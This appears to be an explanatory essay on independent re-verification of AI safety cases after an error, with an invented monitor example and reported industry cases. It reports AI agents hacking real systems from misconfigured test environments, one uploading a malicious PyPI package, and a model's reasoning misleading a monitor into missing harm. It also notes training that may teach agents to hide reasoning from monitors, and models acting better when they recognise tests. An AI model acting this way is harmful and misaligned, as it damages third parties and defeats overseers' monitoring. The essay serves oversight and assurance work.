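# Independent re-verification of an AI developer's safety case after an error is found

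## What a safety case is and what can be wrong with one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, rail and offshore oil write safety cases for their regulators, and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write them too. If someone finds a mistake in a safety case, people whom the developer does not employ can check all or part of it again, which is called independent re-verification. It matters most when the developer has paused a model and wants to return it to use.

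The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Until then, assurance had mostly meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of its whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues made an early proposal to apply safety cases to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that some critics believe they create a false sense of assurance.

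### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objective is the standard for "safe enough", for example a maximum yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths. The argument is the reasoning that the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, including who may use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

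Claims Arguments Evidence is a common notation for showing how the parts of a safety case fit together. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to sketch a case that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. A claim is a statement about the world. Nobody can directly test the broad claims near the top, such as "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", so the developer breaks them down into claims specific enough to test, such as that the model scored no higher than a junior security worker on a set of tasks. Arguments are the reasoning that links one level to the next. Some split a claim into parts, for example by dividing cyber risk into particular kinds of attack, and these need a further claim that the list of parts is complete. Others substitute something measurable for the thing that matters, for example by using a test score to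 represent skill at real attacks, and these need a further claim that the test resembles the real world.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. In a case for a small drone, one claim was that the battery held enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater was "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, which means the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true.

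Under Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out this rule. An unsupported claim may still be true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that an open defeater marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument. But the developer can no longer justifiably cite the case as the reason for thinking the system is safe.

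### Who writes, reviews and decides

The developer normally writes the case because it knows the system best. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and then the board of directors, senior managers or regulator responsible for the decision reads it. The decision is usually whether to deploy a system, but can also be whether to start training one. In the nuclear industry, the regulator must approve a case before licensing a plant.

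In AI, the practice is younger and mostly internal. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. Before a frontier run, the training team would submit a safety case to several senior managers, each with the power to veto it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, with an internal Safety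 Advisory Group and a board committee above it.

Outsiders have reviewed a few such documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months on a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. Anthropic gave outsiders more access in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access to Anthropic's systems comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors.

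Much of what developers publish falls short of a full safety case. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably contain a safety argument, that the model is not capable enough to do great harm, but the argument is implicit, and a safety case has to explain why the results are sufficient. Anthropic's risk reports, which cover the risks from its models, come closer. They set out threat models, evidence, safeguards and an overall judgement, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they come every three to six months. But they assess the company's overall risk, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. When Anthropic published some outlines of safety cases in 2024, it called them sketches and estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

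When a test turns out to be faulty, a reviewer can use a full safety case to look up which claims rest on it. If she has only a system card, she must first reconstruct the argument, and the developer may dispute her reconstruction.

### An invented case

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A company wants to let a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, work on its internal systems. A monitor, which is a second program, reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that the agent writes before it acts) and raises an alarm at harmful behaviour. The company's top-level claim is that the agent is safe enough for this work, and it rests on three others:

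- Claim A: the agent lacks certain dangerous capabilities, so that no single harmful act could be catastrophic. The evidence is a set of capability tests.
- Claim B: the agent attempts a harmful act in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. The evidence is a count from trial tasks.
- Claim C: the monitor catches 95% of harmful acts. The evidence is a test on 1,000 transcripts of harmful behaviour, of which the monitor flagged 950.

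The company has set a limit of 60 missed harmful acts per million tasks. If there are at most 1,000 attempts per million tasks (claim B) and the monitor misses 5% of them (claim C), it misses at most 50, so the agent passes. The agent would still just pass if the monitor caught 94% of attempts.

The example treats the 95% as exact, but a sample of 1,000 transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the true figure could be below 94%. A careful developer would test more transcripts or build the uncertainty into its limit.

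### Five kinds of error

Errors in a safety case differ in where they occur and what it takes to repair them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers into seven categories. The sample is small and includes the team's own work on drones, but three of the categories (evidence validity, logical fallacies and operating context) correspond closely to errors in an AI safety case.

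A fault in training or testing can invalidate evidence while leaving the argument intact. Suppose that a grader, a program that scores the agent's output during training, accidentally scored its chain of thought, as has happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent may have learned to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that the monitor reads, and the monitor may then catch fewer harmful acts than the figure of 950 in 1,000 suggests. Gohar and colleagues give a simpler example, in which engineers derived a drone's maximum safe wind speed from tests without turbulence. Repairing the safety case then requires better evidence, which it may no longer be possible to produce.

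In a wrong inference, the evidence is sound but the conclusion does not follow from it. The company in the example multiplies the attempt rate by the miss rate, which is valid only if the agent's real attempts are as easy to spot as those in the test transcripts. If its few attempts are mostly well hidden, claims B and C can both be correct for the tests behind them while the figure of 50 is wrong. The DeepMind case contained a weak inference of this kind. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned AI under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. The six external reviewers found no formal threat modelling or case studies behind the premise, a gap that rerunning DeepMind's stealth tests would not fill. They also offered a counter-example: in July 2024, one faulty update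 from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

If a safety case relies on a false assumption about the deployment, even a good argument won't apply to how the system is actually used. For example, a company might test its agent without internet access, and one department might later connect it. Such assumptions are hard to check when the developer states them vaguely. DeepMind's case applied to "internal deployment", and its external reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

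A missing hazard is harder to find because no passage in the document is wrong. For example, the coding agent might introduce security holes by mistake, which claim B does not count as harmful attempts and the monitor does not check for. The template by Goemans and colleagues addresses this with a separate claim that the developer has identified all major areas of risk and that the risks remain acceptable when added together. The DeepMind review raised several possible omissions, including harm from simple unreliability and harm from the combination of a human misuser and a scheming model. It also described a slower route to harm, in which staff rely too heavily on a model and let the company's defences decay, and a later model exploits the weakness.

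Finally, a case may be true when it is written but no longer hold after the model changes. Six months into deployment the company updates its coding agent, and the new version can do things that the capability tests behind claim A had ruled out. The mistake would be to keep relying on the old case. This situation is close to normal for AI, since developers work constantly to make their models more capable, and the DeepMind reviewers noted that the case depended on the model lacking some abilities that are commercially desirable. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Buhl and colleagues similarly treat a safety case as a living document, with a list of the changes that require a new version.

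These categories can overlap. For example, an unplanned internet connection makes an assumption about the deployment false, and it may also reveal a hazard that the safety case omitted. Classifying the error still helps in deciding what to do next, because a new test can replace bad evidence but cannot fix a bad inference.

### Why finding an error differs from a first review

An error found in an approved safety case shows that the developer's checks are unreliable, which nobody had shown at the time of the first review. The people who wrote the case and everyone who approved it missed the error. This is a reason to re-examine other claims that went through the same checks, including claims with no logical connection to the faulty one.

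People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of what can follow when people writing a safety case concentrate on proving their claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively searching for defeaters and keeping a record of them. This record is especially useful after an error is found, because the developer may have considered the doubt that proved correct and dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes writing down the reasons for each dismissal and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change.

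The model may also already be in use. Another month of review can then mean more harmful acts, at a rate that nobody knows any longer, whereas before deployment it would delay a benefit. The company in the example thought it was accepting 50 missed acts per million tasks, but with claim C in doubt it has no figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends a way for developers to investigate doubts that arise after deployment as fast as possible, starting with the most significant. That speed is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind review, which took roughly four person-months.

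The developer can stop the harm by pausing the model, but a pause costs money every day. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" from holding models back. Anthropic had also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it, so it shows the cost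 of delay even without an error. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A developer facing such delays has a strong incentive to describe an error as narrowly as it can, and to re-check only the part of the case it has already admitted is wrong.

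## Tracing the error and deciding how much to re-check

Before anyone can decide how much of a safety case to re-check, the developer has to find out which parts the error affects. Engineers do similar work, called change impact analysis, whenever they modify a system that already has a safety case. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) quotes the rule in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, that the analysis must determine which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities the engineers have to repeat. Some engineers call a safety case kept up to date this way a dynamic safety case. The same steps work after an error is found if the developer treats the error as the modification, even though the system itself may not have changed, only what people know about it.

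### From the faulty item to the claims

In the invented case, an engineer discovers that 400 of the 1,000 transcripts in the monitor's test were also in its training data. The monitor had already learned that those 400 were harmful, so its success on them is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones.

The company should first preserve the transcripts, the result for each one, the monitor's training data, the exact version of the monitor and the code that assembled the test. The individual results matter most because the company can use them to calculate separate catch rates for the contaminated and clean transcripts. The monitor caught 398 of the 400 contaminated transcripts (99.5%) and 552 of the 600 clean ones (92%). If the company had kept only the total, 950 out of 1,000, the catch rate on the clean transcripts could be anything from 91.7% (if all 50 misses were among them) to 100%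 (if none were).

The next step is to date the error. Suppose that, according to the logs, engineers retrained the monitor in March using a shared folder that contained the 400 transcripts. The fault then affects every decision since March that relied on the 95% figure, but not tests of the earlier version. Dating an error from its cause is safer than dating it from the first harm anyone noticed, because the error may have begun earlier than that harm.

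The company then begins an extent search, which looks for every model, test and claim affected by the error or others of its kind. It starts by listing the models and tests that this error has affected. Other teams may have trained monitors on the same folder or taken test transcripts from it, and the faulty monitor may watch other agents too.

Each item on the list must then be traced to the claims it supports. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) says that developers have traditionally done this by hand, checking whether the evidence still supports its claims and whether the argument reflects any new safety requirements, then going through the logic again. Software can do part of this work. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a method that needs a model of the system, the safety case, a record of the links between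 the two and a record of what changed. GSN-IA, an algorithm of this kind, labels each element of the safety case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". According to *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021), it has one procedure that traces only direct dependencies and another that finds everything that depends on the change, directly or indirectly.

In the invented case, tracing the error takes only a few steps. The test result supports claim C, and claims B and C together produce the figure that the top-level claim rests on, 50 missed acts per million tasks. With a catch rate of 92%, the monitor misses 8% of the 1,000 attempts per million tasks, or 80, which is above the limit of 60.

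The sample of clean transcripts is smaller than the original one, so the new estimate is less precise. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 600), or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 89.8% to 94.2%, or between 58 and 102 missed acts per million. Meeting the limit requires a catch rate of 94%, so the company can't quite rule out that the monitor still meets it. But a monitor that really caught 94% would miss 48 or more of 600 transcripts only about 3% of the time. Since the company has to show that the monitor meets the limit, a slim possibility that it does is not enough.

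The last step is to mark every claim. A claim stands if the error has not affected its evidence or reasoning. It is suspended if its support is in doubt, which means the company can't rely on it until someone has re-checked it. The company withdraws a claim if the corrected evidence contradicts it. These marks correspond roughly to GSN-IA's "reuse", "recheck" and "revise". At this point the marks are:

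- Claim A (the agent lacks certain dangerous capabilities) stands, because the capability tests did not use the monitor.
- Claim B (at most 1 attempt in 1,000 tasks) stands if staff found the harmful attempts by reading the trial transcripts themselves. If they counted only the monitor's alarms, they missed some attempts. The true number could then be about 1,087 per million, of which the monitor would miss 87.
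- Claim C (the monitor catches 95%) has to be withdrawn, since even the top of the new interval is below 95%.
- The top-level claim is suspended. The company might still rescue it, for example with a better monitor or by giving the agent less dangerous work.

An error doesn't always undermine the top-level claim. If two independent lines of evidence are each enough to support a claim, the claim can still hold when one of them fails. Here the top-level claim needs A, B and C together, so losing any one of them is enough to suspend it.

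The weak point in this procedure is the record of links. According to *ACCESS* (2024), which cites an earlier study, engineers mostly trace the effects of changes by hand, sometimes with no record of links. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews newer approaches, some of which use machine learning or language processing to find the affected parts. Two of the methods it discusses need an existing record of links. One works only with a particular template for machine-learning components, and the other needs a person to filter out false alarms.

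Where no such record exists, a reviewer can start with the assumptions that the safety case depends on most. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report on sabotage, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing". A reviewer can use a list like this after an error, but it won't include dependencies that nobody thought of. For example, two tests may share a data folder even though the written argument doesn't link them.

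### Anthropic's search for affected transcripts

Anthropic carried out a large search for the extent of an error in 2026 and later published what it had missed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests, in which its model Claude does a hacking exercise on a network that should be sealed off. Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all in tests involving an outside company, Irregular. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

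The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an "agentic search", carried out by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed another set involving internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest of the first three incidents was in April, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), so the fourth moved the earliest known harm back by about three months.

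Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included transcripts from non-cyber tests, training environments and subagents, which are helper models directed by another model. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for closer review. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

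This is a much stronger search, but how much it would miss is still hard to know. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence, since a scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it ran the scan. And the reviewer was Claude, which can be misled by another model's reasoning. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the PyPI transcript to one of its Claude-based monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's chain of thought had persuaded it that the environment was a simulation. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. The wide scan was a different system and did find the PyPI incident, but the same weakness could have made it miss others.

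Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as well. In July it called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. By then its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers can run this test only if they have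 kept both the transcript and the model.

The change of explanation affects how much to re-check. If the only fault was an open connection, Anthropic needed to check its test environments. But if the model tends to explain away signs that it is doing real harm, that is a reason to doubt any claim about how rarely it attempts harm, such as claim B in the invented case.

Anthropic reported its own omission and change of mind, so none of this suggests that it hid anything. But it searched only transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and such a search can't show that the belief is wrong. An outside reviewer should therefore check how the developer chose what to search, and examine some of what it left out.

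Random sampling could reveal a large missing category but might miss rare incidents. If a reviewer reads 300 random transcripts from the excluded group and none had internet access, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group did. But 1% of 481 million is still 4.8 million transcripts, and the four known incidents involved only seven runs. A better method is to read a few transcripts from every test environment, because a wrong setting is likely to affect many runs in the same environment. The reviewer can also plant known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the developer's scan finds.

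Preparing the material for outside review exposed the gap, so the review was useful before METR had published any findings. METR's agreement for its investigation covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can test the boundary too. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

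### Three scopes for the re-check

Once the developer has traced the error, the re-check can cover the corrected item only, every claim that depends on it, or the whole case.

Re-checking only the corrected item is reasonable for an isolated slip, provided that the developer can show what caused it and that nothing else shares the cause, and that the claims the item supports still hold after the correction. Suppose the monitor in the invented case had flagged 948 transcripts, but someone had typed 950. The estimate of missed acts would rise from 50 to 52, still under the limit of 60, and a reviewer would need little more than the original results to confirm the correction. The developer should still correct the other documents that quote the old number.

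The contaminated test needs more re-checking than this, because the correction changes a claim that other claims use. The reviewer should re-check claim C, the calculation of missed acts, the top-level claim and any other safety case that cites the same monitor. She needs the test data and access to the monitor. If the developer repairs the monitor, she also needs a new test that the developer has not used to develop or repair it. She can stop at the dependent claims only if the record of dependencies is reliable. If the developer drew up that record after finding the error, she should trace some of the links herself.

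The reviewer needs to re-check the whole case when nobody can say which claims depend on the error, or when the developer can't establish when the error began or what caused it. A full review is also necessary if the model has changed substantially since the developer wrote the case, if an extent search has already missed something important, or if the error is in the reasoning that connects the main claims. A missing hazard is often an error of this last kind, because it casts doubt on the claim that the list of hazards was complete. A full review can take months, as the review of DeepMind's case did, and the reviewer needs much broader access because she can't know in advance which records will matter.

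One could argue that the developer should re-check the whole case by default and have to justify anything narrower. That would counter its incentive to describe the error narrowly. But if every error leads to months of review, staff have less reason to look for errors, and a manager has more reason to call one a typo. The developer can reduce this problem by writing down the conditions for each scope of re-check before anyone finds an error, so that it doesn't have to negotiate them while a pause is costing it money.

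### Whether one error is evidence of others

How much one error should raise suspicion of other claims that passed the same checks depends on how many items people have already examined. Suppose 90% of companies are careful and 1% of their evidence is faulty, while the other 10% are careless and 20% of theirs is faulty. If a reviewer picks one item of evidence at random and finds it faulty, the probability that the company is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the probability that the next item is faulty rises from about 3% to 14%.

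If she had checked 200 items and found the same single fault, the company would almost certainly be careful, because a careless one would have had about 40 faults. The fault is the same in both cases, so a developer that wants a narrow re-check should report how many comparable items it has examined, who examined them and what they found.

The cause of an error also matters in deciding what to re-check. In Anthropic's search, all four incidents came from tests that the same partner had built. The wide scan found no others as severe, even though it covered many kinds of tests and training. Errors of this type seem to have clustered around one source, which is a reason to concentrate on work that shares a cause with the known error instead of suspecting everything equally.

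But the scan looked for one type of error, and when Anthropic examined the incidents it found other types. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and set a task with no permitted solution, and it thinks other gaps probably remain. One of its monitors would have missed the most worrying incident. An open internet connection did not cause any of these weaknesses. Still, a close look at almost any complicated system will turn up problems, and we can't tell from one company's experience whether a known error makes other problems more likely.

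In the invented case, the cause was a shared folder that mixed test material with training data, so the company should check whether the same thing happened elsewhere. If the trial tasks behind claim B were in the agent's training data, the agent may have learned to behave well on those particular tasks, and the attempt rate could be higher on new ones. The company should suspend claim B until someone has checked this, even though nothing in the written argument connects the claim to the monitor's test. The capability tests behind claim A are less of a concern, because training on them would probably make the agent look more capable than it is, which would count against claim A, that the agent lacks those capabilities.

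### Confirming the developer's work or testing by other methods

The reviewer also has to decide how to re-check the claims that are in scope. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing its robustness. To confirm the work, an assessor may repeat the developer's tests, review whether its methods measure what they should, or examine the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. To test robustness, she applies methods of her own choosing to the same safety claims.

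The difference matters a lot after an error. If a reviewer repeated the original test in the invented case, with the same 1,000 transcripts and the same monitor, the monitor would flag about 950 again, so the replication would succeed even though the figure was wrong. A review of the method could find the problem if the reviewer asked where the transcripts came from. If she instead wrote new transcripts that were about as hard to detect as the company's clean ones, she would probably get a catch rate near 92%, even without knowing about the shared folder.

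Repeating the developer's tests is still useful because a review of the method can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran a test, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect results. But replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. The model's answers may also vary from one run to the next.

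The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, while those near or above one may also benefit from robustness testing. Its report describes members' practices rather than a standard, and it concerns ordinary assessments in which no error has been found. The same idea can be applied after an error by looking at the margin of safety. A mistyped result that leaves a claim far inside its limit needs only confirmation. In the invented case, the catch rate had only one percentage point to spare even before the correction, and the fault was in the company's method, so the monitor needs independent testing and the claims that depend on it need confirmation. If the whole case is in doubt, confirmation alone would leave the reviewer relying on methods she has reason to distrust.

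### Six questions for planning the review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out six questions for planning an outside review: who should conduct it, what information the reviewer should use, how to assess compliance, what the company should disclose, how the findings should affect the company's actions, and when reviews should happen. Anyone planning a re-verification has to answer the same questions, although the paper's subject is narrower than a safety case. It covers whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is its policy for managing severe risks, but not whether the framework is good enough. A company could comply perfectly with its framework and still have the wrong catch rate.

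Homewood and colleagues compare reviews without a schedule, reviews at fixed intervals and reviews after particular events, such as a major incident. Even their most comprehensive option is a review every 12 months, partly because reviews after events could burden a company with several models. An error in a safety case needs its own review when it is found, because the annual one could come months after the company had restarted the model. The annual review is still useful for finding errors that nobody has noticed.

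The choice of reviewer depends on the work. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance reviews and for handling sensitive information, but not for knowledge of AI. Firms that evaluate AI models know the technology well, but in 2025 had no experience of compliance reviews. All but the cheapest of Homewood and colleagues' proposals combine an accounting firm with technical experts. An extent search needs both, because the reviewers have to follow the records from the shared folder to every test that used it, then judge whether the results are still valid.

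The reviewer can assess compliance by grading the company directly against the wording of its framework, or by breaking the framework down into specific checks, called controls. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is that a safety case stays accurate after deployment, and the controls include making two staff members responsible for monitoring the case and holding a meeting about it after each release. After an error, a reviewer could check whether those meetings took place and whether anyone raised the problem. That would help her date the error and judge whether the same weakness could have affected other claims.

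The findings of a compliance review could have no effect on the company's plans, or could delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas or in all areas. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company eager to proceed may make inadequate fixes to end a delay. They suggest that, before the review begins, the company define the key areas and the actions it would delay. They also allow the company to decide which findings it agrees with. That may be acceptable in a voluntary compliance review, but after an error it would let the company decide whether its own claims remain suspended.

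Disclosure can range from nothing to a detailed report with planned follow-up actions. After an error, even a short summary should cover what the reviewer re-checked and why, because "the reviewer found no further errors" means little if she looked only at the corrected item.

How much a reviewer can trace and re-check depends on the information she has. Homewood and colleagues list sources ranging from organisation charts and board minutes to system logs, test results and direct access to a model. Board minutes probably wouldn't reveal that 400 transcripts were in the wrong folder. A reviewer with only the developer's written account can examine its reasoning, but she can't search for errors that the account leaves out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had this limit because it was based solely on Anthropic's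 internal risk report.

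## What outside reviewers need to see

An outside reviewer can find an error only if it has left a trace in something she can examine. In the invented case, the contaminated test left a trace in the monitor's training data but not in the written safety case. Besides the written safety case, a developer can give reviewers access to its test results, training records, model, staff, and record of who knew what and when. Each can reveal some errors but not others.

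### The written case

A reviewer who has only the written case can still find a bad inference, a missing hazard or a vague scope, because these are faults in the text. For example, a reader needs only the table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) to question one of its arguments. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on four supporting claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests for misalignment. It concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" in two of these claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the supporting claims, which is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are at least partly independent.

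A reviewer who reads only the written safety case can't find a false statement of fact in it. For example, a company might report that its monitor caught 950 of 1,000 harmful transcripts. That sentence would read the same whether or not the company had already trained the monitor on 400 of them.

A reviewer needs the private version of a developer's report, and the public one as well if she is to judge whether it gives a fair impression. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public version would have thought the company was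 further from a twofold speed-up, and more certain of this, than it was. Anthropic gave METR both versions of an earlier report, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### Test results and transcripts

Reviewers can find mistakes in counting, scoring and selection by checking individual results. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its evidence included an internal survey about the use of the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. In a survey of 20 people, a single answer accounts for five percentage points. METR also objected to the sample size, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. A reader could raise those objections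 from a good summary, but could catch the miscount only by comparing the summary with the individual answers.

Outside reviewers need logs from real use that show which safeguards ran on which traffic. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, it ran 133 million contractor chats without them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the classifiers would not have revealed this, since they may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on.

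Results come only from tests that the developer ran and kept, so they don't help with a hazard that no test covered. The developer may also unknowingly hand over an incomplete set, as Anthropic nearly did in August when its first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth hacking incident. A reviewer should therefore ask for an inventory of every test and dataset, including those the developer considers irrelevant. An inventory reveals much less than the contents, and the reviewer can use it to request what the developer left out.

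### Training records and grader code

Tests measure how a model behaves, but reviewers also need training records to see how it came to behave that way. These records include the training data, the settings of each run, the saved versions of the model, and the graders' code. In the hypothetical case, the list of files used in the March retraining is the only proof of the contamination.

A reviewer also needs the training records if a grader has accidentally scored the agent's chain of thought, because that fault may itself have made the transcripts look harmless. The grader's code may not be enough to find the fault, since it shows only what the grader would do with a given input. To see what text the grader actually received, she needs the settings and logs of the particular run. She also needs the code as it stood on the day of that run, because engineers may have changed it since.

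Reviewers can also use training records to rule out an explanation. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026, it had data on training compute, the computation used to make a model. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving more quickly.

Reviewers can't determine the effect of a fault from these records. The records establish that the monitor was trained on the 400 transcripts, but to learn how much this inflated the catch rate, someone has to run the monitor on transcripts that weren't used to train it.

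### The model and its earlier versions

A reviewer with access to the model can run tests that the developer did not design. In a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

Independent testing can also support a claim after the original argument for it has failed. In its May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the February report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key domain.

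After an error, the reviewer should also ask for earlier versions. In the invented case, the monitor caught 99.5% of the contaminated transcripts and 92% of the clean ones. It may have learned the contaminated transcripts during training, or they may have been easier to catch. The reviewer can find out by running the February version of the monitor, which had not seen any of the transcripts, on both groups. If it catches about 92% of each, the contamination explains the gap. If it also catches 99.5% of the contaminated transcripts, those transcripts were easier, and the company needs a test that is harder as well as clean. The reviewer can make this comparison only if the company kept the February version.

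Running a model is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a reviewer wants to confirm claim B, that the agent attempts a harmful act in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. To be 95% confident, she would need to see no attempts in about 3,000 tasks, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Running the model also wouldn't show her how the company uses it. If one department has connected the agent to the internet, she couldn't tell from the copy in her sealed environment.

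### Interviews and the record of decisions

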